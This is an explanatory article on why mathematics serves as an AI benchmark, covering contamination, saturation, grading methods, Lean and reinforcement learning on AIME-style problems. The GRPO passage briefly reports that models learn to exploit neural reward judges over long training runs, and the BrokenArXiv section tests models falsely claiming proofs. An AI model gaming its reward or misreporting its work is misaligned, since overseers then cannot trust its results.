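# Mathematics as a benchmark for frontier AI: why it was chosen and what the scores show

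## What a benchmark measures and why mathematics suits one

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems and track them over time. Many of the best-known benchmarks use mathematics. Since 2021 developers have tested their systems on school exercises, then on contest problems and research questions, and in 2026 on famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Most of these systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in text. Hardly anyone needs a machine to sit a school exam, but people quote the scores because they take them as a sign of some wider ability.

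Getting from a score to a wider ability takes two inferences. A model that answers 90% of a set of word problems correctly has shown only that it can answer those problems. Concluding that it reasons well about mathematics is the first inference, and expecting it to do well at contract law is the second. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks the first inference into three parts: the ability of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with a stored answer.

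Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot directly observe traits such as personality. For mathematics, Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), a school contest that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a high score is poor evidence of skill at calculating with large, awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

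Even a valid test stops being useful for comparing leading models once it is saturated, meaning that they all score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The 2025 AIME is an example. MathArena, a testing project at ETH Zurich, ran each model four times on the 30 questions, for a total of 120 answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 95.0% of them right and xAI's Grok 4 got 90.8%. The paper treats each answer as a coin toss with probability *p* of being right, which gives a score a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/120. By that rough estimate, the difference between the two models has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the 4.2-point gap is smaller than the roughly 6.5 points needed to rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence.

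*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) applied a similar calculation to the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Older tests tended to be more saturated, and tests with more questions less so. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 tests did this, so the evidence is weak.

Keeping test questions secret is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by showing a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the first 60% of each of 500 questions from MATH, a public collection of school contest problems. The model wrote out the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these unfinished questions correctly. On a set of newer questions,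 it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. A milder form of contamination can occur without any leaked questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has seen 10,000 exercises of one type can treat the next as a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen three would have to work it out.

### Why mathematics?

These problems also affect benchmarks in other subjects, and mathematics has real advantages over the alternatives. The first advantage usually given is precision. The question "For how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" has one meaning and one answer (seven), whereas two readers who ask for a good summary of a report may want different things.

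Mathematical questions can be made precise, but this takes work and covers only part of the subject. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MathArena team builds its monthly set of research questions from new papers. An AI model first reads the abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers. Further passes and a human reviewer then check that each remaining question includes every definition it needs and has a single answer. Mathematics also involves choosing good definitions and recognizing which questions are worth answering, and these skills don't fit the format.

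The second attraction is cheap checking. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, lists automatic verification, free of subjective judgment and expensive tests, among the reasons researchers like the subject. The sums involved can be small: Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 on queries to evaluate more than 50 models on 162 problems. (The same cheap checking later made mathematics useful for training models as well as for testing them.)

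People seldom dispute whether a mathematical result is correct, but they do argue about its significance. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, once announced that the company's models had found solutions to ten problems listed as open. Most had come from deep searches of the existing literature, but many readers thought he was claiming new proofs, and a public row with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Checking the solutions automatically would not have settled the row, which was about who had found them first.

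Mathematics also offers a very wide range of difficulty. *AI in math*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks results, gives this as a reason for testing models on mathematics, since the hardest problems reach the edge of human knowledge. When a test becomes too easy for models, researchers can move to a harder one without changing subject. But difficulty here means difficulty for people, and a model that solves very hard problems can still fail easier ones. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Greg Burnham reported that GPT-5.5 Pro, then a leading model, still regularly failed one GSM8K question, although it is something of a trick question that people also get wrong. By then, a slightly older model in the same series had solved a problem that had defeated professional mathematicians.

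Contests make it possible to compare AI models with people. The top 1% of entrants averaged 84.4% on the 2025 AIME and 66.8% at that year's Harvard–MIT tournament, while GPT-5 scored 95.0% and 88.3%. Contests also carry prestige, since newspaper readers who have never seen an olympiad problem know what a gold medal is. Skuse notes that prize winners at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, are disproportionately likely to make important discoveries later, and cites Maryam Mirzakhani and Terence Tao. But a medal predicts a person's career partly because a teenager who wins one can also hold a conversation, learn from a supervisor and stay with a project for years. A program with the same marks may have none of these abilities.

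These are all reasons of convenience, with the partial exception of the medals. They explain why there are so many mathematics scores, and they would hold even if skill in mathematics had no connection with any other skill. Burnham also notes that real tasks seldom have short answers that are simply right or wrong. Much other work therefore lacks the features that make mathematics easy to test.

Bubeck, by contrast, argues that mathematics reveals a more general ability. According to The Decoder, he says that a proof can require consistent reasoning over hours, days or even years, and that a single mistake invalidates the proof. A system that succeeds must therefore be able to find and fix its own errors. Bubeck thinks artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work, needs exactly this ability, and he expects it to carry over to fields such as biology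 and materials science.

Suppose a system gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, independently, and never checks its work. It will complete a 100-step argument without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a 1,000-step argument about once in 23,000 attempts. Such a system cannot reliably write long proofs unless it becomes far more accurate or learns to catch its mistakes.

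The argument has two gaps, however. The first is that a person may be making the corrections. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA who now works at OpenAI, used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimization theory in twelve hours over three evenings. Ryu checked the work, caught the errors and steered the model towards promising directions, so the result is good evidence that the two together could correct errors but weaker evidence that the model could do so alone. The second gap is that skill at finding errors in mathematics may not transfer to other fields. A careful reader can find a false step in a proof as soon as it is written down, whereas a bad assumption in a drug programme may look fine for years. Bubeck offers two reasons to think the skill might transfer: OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, and schools teach the subject to people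 who will never write a proof because it forces them to think logically.

Both are reasons to expect some carry-over, but measuring it requires experiments. The early signs are mixed even between neighbouring fields. In September 2026 Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of all rivals on mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The argument seems strongest when success in mathematics is treated as a minimum requirement. A system that loses track of a long proof will probably lose track of other long tasks too, but following a proof to the end is only one kind of hard test.

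### Three ways to grade

Bubeck's argument also assumes that somebody examines the steps, but many mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer. A program compares the model's answer with a stored one, and the main technical difficulty is that one answer can take many forms. A scorer has to treat "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" as the same set. MathArena long used a program that parsed formulas, found it increasingly brittle as the problems got harder, and switched in August 2026 to a language model as judge. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the judge on earlier answers and found that it agreed with the true verdict 99.65% of the time, so the problem of matching answers is more or less solved.

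Checking only the final answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model may have guessed, spotted a pattern in small cases, or made two errors that cancelled. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a short-answer score can hide. Grok 4 got 73.1% on the paper's 400 olympiad-style problems with short answers, but earned 18.6% of the points when human experts marked its full proofs on 30 advanced problems. Part of the drop is because the proof problems were harder, and on an easier set of proofs it earned 46.7%. Newer models are much stronger and more open about guessing. In MathArena's August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol labelled every one of its wrong answers a guess. That helps anyone who reads the whole reply, but scoring the answer alone still gives a lucky guess full marks.

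Human marking of written proofs closes that gap, but it takes a lot of expert work. For olympiad problems, the MathArena team had experts draw up a marking scheme, because contests typically do not publish theirs. Two judges then independently graded each anonymised solution and justified their marks. Few groups can do this for every new model. Markers also tire, and even a careful reader can miss a plausible false step in a long argument.

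Partial credit makes average scores harder to interpret. Luong and colleagues suggest 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results and 0 for the rest, but let markers use any whole number in between. An average of 50% could mean that half the proofs were perfect, or that nearly all were half-finished. Language models can mark proofs faster than people, but they have biases, including a preference for their own output.

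One of MathArena's tests, BrokenArXiv, does not need expert markers. The team asks a model to try to prove a statement that recent research has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to check whether the model claimed one. GPT-6.1 Sol claimed none on the August set. The test measures honesty about failure, though, so a model could do well without being able to prove anything.

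The third way is to have a computer check the proof itself, which the programming language Lean makes possible. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as code, and Lean accepts the code only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Fatigue and a convincing tone, which can sway a human grader, don't affect this check.

Lean can still certify the wrong theorem, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. Subtraction is a common trap. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the seemingly obvious claim that (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* is false in Lean when *n* is 0. A slip like this can make a hard theorem trivial or impossible to prove, and someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement to catch it. Lean also doesn't check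 whether a theorem is new or interesting.

A failure in Lean is harder to interpret than a success. Formal proofs are harder for models to write than ordinary ones, so a model may understand an argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Some specialised systems have also cost over $50 per problem. People used to have to translate problems into formal language by hand, as they did when Google DeepMind's systems attempted the 2024 olympiad.

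### Theorem provers and chess before 2019

Machine proof is as old as AI. In December 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". *Allen Newell*, a biographical account from National Academies Press, says people usually regard the program as the birth of the field. Its makers tried to publish the results with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was unwilling, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1966 a program helped settle a small open question, when its user noticed that an equation it had derived while working towards a known theorem gave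 the answer. The two larger predictions took about forty years to come true, as Beeson recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*.

In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. Two are the ordinary rules that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The third is n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*, where n stands for "not". Robbins could not prove the conjecture, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it too. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that EQP, a program McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, found a proof in October 1996 after a search of about eight days. Because proofs found by programs are "always questionable", McCune had a second program rebuild the proof in full detail and a third, simple enough for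 people to inspect, check it. Lean checks proofs in much the same way.

People contributed more to the result than the *New York Times* suggested in its front-page story, which treated it as a sign of reasoning power. EQP proved that a certain condition holds, but a mathematician, Steve Winker, had shown by hand years earlier that this condition was enough to establish the result. Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes McCune's caution that the user ran the program many times, watched the output and adjusted the search, rather than simply pushing a button.

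Chess followed in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For decades people had treated the game as a measure of machine intelligence. According to a University of Chicago item about Argonne National Laboratory, Larry Wos, a senior mathematician there, thought the Robbins proof was "a far bigger deal" because a chess computer solves a single problem when it picks a move. Both programs did something that would have marked a person as exceptionally clever, but Deep Blue could only play chess and EQP worked only with equations. A language model that writes proofs can also do unrelated things, such as read a news story, so its mathematics might reflect a broader ability that Deep Blue and EQP could not have had.

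## GSM8K and MATH: school and contest problems with a single answer

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released millions of school mathematics questions generated by a program. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) describes the questions, which cover topics from a national school curriculum up to age 16. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the stored one character for character. They trained several small neural networks on only these questions. The best network, a transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, got 76% of new questions right when they were of a familiar kind and 50% when they went beyond its training, for example by using larger numbers. It correctly answered 14 of 40 questions from real exams for British 16-year-olds, which is about an E grade.

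The network could add long strings of random numbers, but it gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. One version correctly answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but answered 69 when the full stop was missing. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned shallow tricks instead of working through the calculations. The questions also contained very little ordinary language, so they were a poor fit for the large language models that arrived a year later. The two benchmarks that made mathematics a standard part of testing those models came out in 2021 and used problems written by people.

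### Two benchmarks from 2021

GSM8K ("grade school math") consists of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired freelancers to write the first thousand and a data-labelling company, Surge AI, to supply the rest. The writers could start from draft questions generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Other workers then solved every problem, and the team repaired or dropped those where the answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller sample, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreements. If those problems are faulty, a model that solves every problem correctly would score only about 98%.

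OpenAI's best system in 2021 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. This was nearly twice GPT-3's score after ordinary training on the same kind of problem.

MATH is much harder than GSM8K. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American school contests, including the AIME, and kept 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he could choose. The answer is seven, because there is one all-yellow pair and six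 pairs of two colours. Each stored solution has its final answer in a box, made with a standard typesetting command, so that the scoring program can find it. The program follows fixed rules to count equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, six university students each had an hour to do 20 of the problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, and the other four got 13, 14, 15 and 18. Later writers have continued to cite the lowest score. Skuse, for example, gives 40% as the score of an average computer science PhD student, but it was one person's score on 20 questions, with a standard error of about 11 points.

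Cobbe and colleagues estimated that if only model size changed, scoring 80% on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the same assumption, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that 40% on MATH would take 10³⁵. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹. Both teams concluded, correctly, that progress would need better methods, though these came sooner than the tone of either paper suggests.

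### Why it helps to write out the steps

The simplest of these methods was to have the model write out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives this example from GSM8K: Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes. He scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. How many points does he score in total?

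A solver has to see that the 25% applies to the points and not to the minutes, work out the second score (4 × 1.25 = 5), and add the two scores to get 9. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, got 9 when it wrote these steps out as sentences. When it had to go straight to a single equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the answer as 6. It had wrongly taken a quarter of the 20 minutes, and it also got the sum wrong, because 4 + 20 × 0.25 is 9. With a calculator to do the sum, its answer would have been marked correct despite the faulty reasoning.

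A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and does a fixed amount of computation for each one. If it answers at once, it has to interpret the question, find the second score and do the addition before it produces its first token. If it first writes that Mike scored 5 points in the second half, the 5 becomes part of its input, and only 4 + 5 remains. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

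The content of the written steps seems to matter, and the steps have to come before the answer. Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K without any working and 14.3% with it. To test whether the extra text helps only by giving the model more computing time, they had it print a row of dots before its answer, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the text helps only by making relevant facts easier to retrieve, they had the model write its explanation after the answer, and it scored 6.1%.

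Wei and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, from 17.9% to 56.9% without extra training, by putting eight worked examples in front of each question. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters got worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and based their answers on it. That probably explains why Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite effect a year earlier, when their 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 6.9% to 5.3% on MATH after writing out full solutions.

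The technique also helped outside mathematics. PaLM's score rose from 49.0% to 65.3% on questions about dates and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether statements about sport were plausible, but by less than two points on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Word problems had turned out to be a good way to study a general weakness of language models, though these results don't show that a model which gets better at arithmetic gets better at anything else.

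### How the scores reached the ceiling

| System | GSM8K | MATH | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at release, 2021 | 55% | 6.9% | Cobbe and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| PaLM with worked examples, 2022 | 56.9% | 8.8% | Wei and colleagues; Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Minerva, one answer, 2022 | 58.8% | 33.6% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Minerva, majority vote, 2022 | 78.5% | 50.3% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
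| GPT-4, 2023 | 92% | – | Skuse |
| o1, 2024 | – | 94.8% | Skuse |

The big jump on MATH came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They kept the formulas intact, which ordinary cleaning of web text tends to destroy. The further training raised scores more than greater size did. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on MATH, while the original PaLM, with more than sixty times as many, scored 8.8%.

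The rest of the score came from majority voting, in which the largest Minerva model wrote 64 solutions to each MATH problem and submitted the most common answer. This works because incorrect solutions usually give many different answers, so the correct answer is often the most common. The model scored 50.3%, far above what professional forecasters had predicted in 2021. This result came 15 months after the estimate that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%.

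Some of those correct answers came from bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH questions and estimated that 8% of its right answers, and 30% of those at the hardest of the five levels, came with faulty or incomplete working. The samples are small, but they suggest that grading only the final answer overstated the model's ability most on the hardest problems, which were the ones people cared about most.

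GPT-4 effectively saturated GSM8K in March 2023, 17 months after the benchmark came out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that OpenAI included practice problems from both GSM8K and MATH in the model's training data. OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test questions were not among them, but still advised readers to treat the result as reflecting something between general skill and tuning for the benchmark. MATH remained useful until 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, both tests were by then "no longer effective at differentiating models", so OpenAI reported AIME results instead.

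### Fresh problems and altered ones

Both test sets had been public since 2021, so contamination was an obvious worry.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gave the most direct test. The team, mostly at the data company Scale AI, had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from any language model. They matched this set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems, and kept it private. A model whose GSM8K score came only from learning to solve this type of problem should do equally well on both sets.

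Some models' scores dropped, by as much as 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. The first version singled out Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. The leading models of the day, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorized part of it, though the relationship was loose. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they could not have seen. The statistical test in *ConStat* (2024) also flagged GSM8K results from several smaller open models, including StableLM-2 and InternLM-2-Math.

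Later that year, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models scored a little lower on the new versions, and their scores varied from one batch of 100 questions to the next. The scores of the strongest models, such as GPT-4o, barely changed. A second experiment added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Scores fell much more than in the first experiment, by as much as 65 points for the weakest models and by 17.5 points for an early version of o1.

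Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models match patterns and do not truly reason. The evidence from the changed numbers is weak because scores vary by chance from one batch of questions to the next. A model that gets 90% of such questions right will usually score between about 84% and 96% on a batch of 100. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this point in a 2025 reply, and added that the new versions often used larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

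The errors caused by irrelevant sentences are harder to explain away. A solver who understands the kiwi problem knows that small kiwis still count toward the total. School problems rarely contain useless facts, however, so a pupil may also assume that every fact matters, and the paper has no human scores for comparison. The result still looks like a real weakness of the 2024 models, though a smaller one in the model that reasoned at greater length. It is poor evidence of a permanent limit, because models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

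### What contamination does to a score

Comparing old and new problems can reveal that something is wrong, but not how much leaked text it takes to raise a score. To measure this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training text. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum.

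The contaminated models' scores came from memorization, not mathematical skill. The models got almost nothing right when the problems were reworded or the numbers changed. At high levels of contamination, making the model choose its words more randomly cut the score by a factor of up to 40, presumably because one wrong word can stop it from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution.

The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the experiment, a large share for one benchmark. Frontier models train on far more text, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra fresh text dilutes the effect of the copies. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Although nobody can safely extrapolate from models this small to GPT-4, the experiment makes it less likely that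 a few stray copies on the web account for a score of 90%.

The same team also found that a widely used scoring program was rejecting about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions. Some scores that researchers obtained with it before late August 2025 may therefore be too low.

Some released models have memorized test questions, as the Qwen model that could complete MATH problems word for word showed. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of memorization in four other small models, on 21% to 78% of GSM8K questions and 26% to 71% of MATH questions, depending on the model. It found no such signs in any of the four on a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operations, which no model could have seen. But this version is so unusual that it may differ from the original in more ways than whether a model has seen it.

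A chain of thought can also hide memorization, because a model that has memorized the answer may still write out plausible working. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, therefore make the model answer immediately and compare its results on the original questions with its results on reworded versions that have new numbers of similar size. A model that can calculate the answers without written working should do equally well on both, while one that has memorized them should do better on the originals. They report contamination in both commercial and open models, including prominent ones. This shows that the models have memorized some answers, but not how many of those questions they would have got wrong if allowed to write out their working.

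The leading models' gains on GSM8K were mostly real, since they did about as well on problems written later. Many smaller models owed part of their scores to memorisation. None of these checks fully covers the milder form of contamination, practice on similar exercises. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 44.6% on GSM8K. After training on synthetic problems in the same style, written by GPT-3.5, it scored 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised the figure to 81.5%. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a model would need nearly eight million times as many parameters to score that high. The small model had learned to solve school word problems, including new ones, but its score is much weaker evidence of other abilities than a similar score from a model that had not practised for the test.

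## AIME: how checkable answers became a training method

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives school students three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it as the middle stage of a longer competition. The MAA invites roughly the top 2.5% to 5% of entrants from two easier contests, and the best scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. Each correct answer earns one point, and wrong answers lose no points. Even in this selected group, the median score is usually between 4 and 6, according to Vals AI's *AIME*, a results page from a company that tests models.

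A program can mark the exam by comparing two whole numbers, without having to recognize equivalent forms of the same answer, as it must with MATH. Guessing hardly helps, since a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, compared with one in four on an ordinary multiple-choice question.

With GSM8K and MATH saturated, OpenAI made the AIME a headline score when it announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI reported that on that year's exams, its earlier model GPT-4o averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 15 (12%), while o1 averaged 11.1 (74%) with one attempt at each question. With a majority vote over 64 solutions per question, o1 averaged 12.5 (83%). When a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 solutions per question, o1 averaged 13.9 (93%).

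OpenAI used the last figure to place o1 among the top 500 students in the country. A student gets only one attempt, so 11.1 is the fairer score to compare with students' results. The number of attempts is part of the scaffold, which is the software and settings around a model during a test. Here, allowing more attempts raised the score by 19 percentage points with no change to the model.

OpenAI also published two graphs showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with the computing power used to train it and with the computing power it used when answering. Both graphs showed computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required several times as much of it. OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, but gave few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full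 description of how to train a model this way.

### From answer key to reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. Nobody has to write out example solutions or judge the model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek used the technique to train a model called R1-Zero. One step of the training works like this:

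1. The training program picks 32 questions that have stored answers. DeepSeek's mathematics questions range from regional contests to international olympiads.
2. The model writes 16 solutions to each question, with the reasoning first and the answer in a set place. It chooses its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
3. A fixed rule gives a solution 1 if its answer matches the stored one and 0 if it does not. A second reward, with equal weight, encourages the model to keep to the format.
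4. The program compares each solution's reward with the rewards of the other solutions to the same question.
5. It then adjusts the model to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The fourth step gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization. If the rewards in a group are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the advantage of solution *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

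Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two reach the right answer. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The program raises the probability of every token in the two right solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the program caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

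If only one solution in eight is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If seven are right, each gets only +0.38. A correct solution therefore changes the model much more when the question is hard. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the all-wrong case as a critical difficulty, and notes that a later variant called DAPO filters such questions out.

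The method therefore needs a model that already gets some hard questions right. DeepSeek started from a base model trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and says this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, normally trains a second model of similar size to predict the eventual reward from a half-written solution. This is difficult when later steps may overturn earlier ones. Comparing solutions within a group removes the need for this second model. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges over long training runs.

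An answer key is harder to game, but it rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. Every token in a successful solution gets the same credit, including those in mistaken steps. AIME-style questions reduce this problem because lucky guesses are rare. DeepSeek also trained on 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, where a random guess is rewarded between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

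### What the training achieved

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per question, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With majority voting, it reached 86.7%. (Some later papers give 71.0% instead of 77.9%, a figure from the first version of DeepSeek's paper, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records.) The finished product, R1, had further training to make its writing readable and scored 79.8%.

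DeepSeek never showed R1-Zero how to lay out a solution, but during training the model's solutions grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work. Some of these behaviors may have come from the base model's training data, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in that data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

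The gains held up in outside testing. Vals AI ran each model on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025 eight times. R1 scored 74.0% and o1 71.5%, while two versions of GPT-4o scored 12% and 14%.

Small models gained more from imitating a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's written solutions scored 72.6% on the 2024 exam, while one that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A small model's high AIME score may therefore be due more to the solutions it was trained on than to its own reinforcement learning.

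### What a 15-question exam can measure

Each question on a single exam is worth 6.7 percentage points. The MAA sets two versions a year, and testers usually combine them, which lowers this to 3.3 points. That is still large compared with the gains many papers report.

Random variation between runs adds to the problem. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 questions, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across three contest-style tests, with the 2024 AIME among the most variable. Moving one model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They also retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models whose makers had reported gains from extra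 reinforcement learning, and found that the gains were no larger than the starting model's random variation.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would cut the 8 points in the example to about 2.6. Averages of fewer runs can still mislead. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one small model's score on the 2024 AIME ranged from 42.9% to 47.5% across three trials, even though each trial averaged eight attempts. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of which 30 questions the examiners chose. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested models on AIME papers going back to 1983 and found that scores varied widely from one year's exam to another.

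The questions and their solutions also appear online soon after each exam. Balunovic and colleagues on the MathArena team checked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. A drop between the two years could mean that the 2025 exam was harder, so they also compared the models with the students who took each exam. A model at a given human percentile in one year should be near the same percentile in the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT tournament, which is less famous and so less likely to be in training data.

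Even a new exam can include questions similar to ones already online. The team used an AI search tool to look for the 2025 AIME questions and found similar versions of eight of the 30. Most of the eight were among the easier questions, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results.

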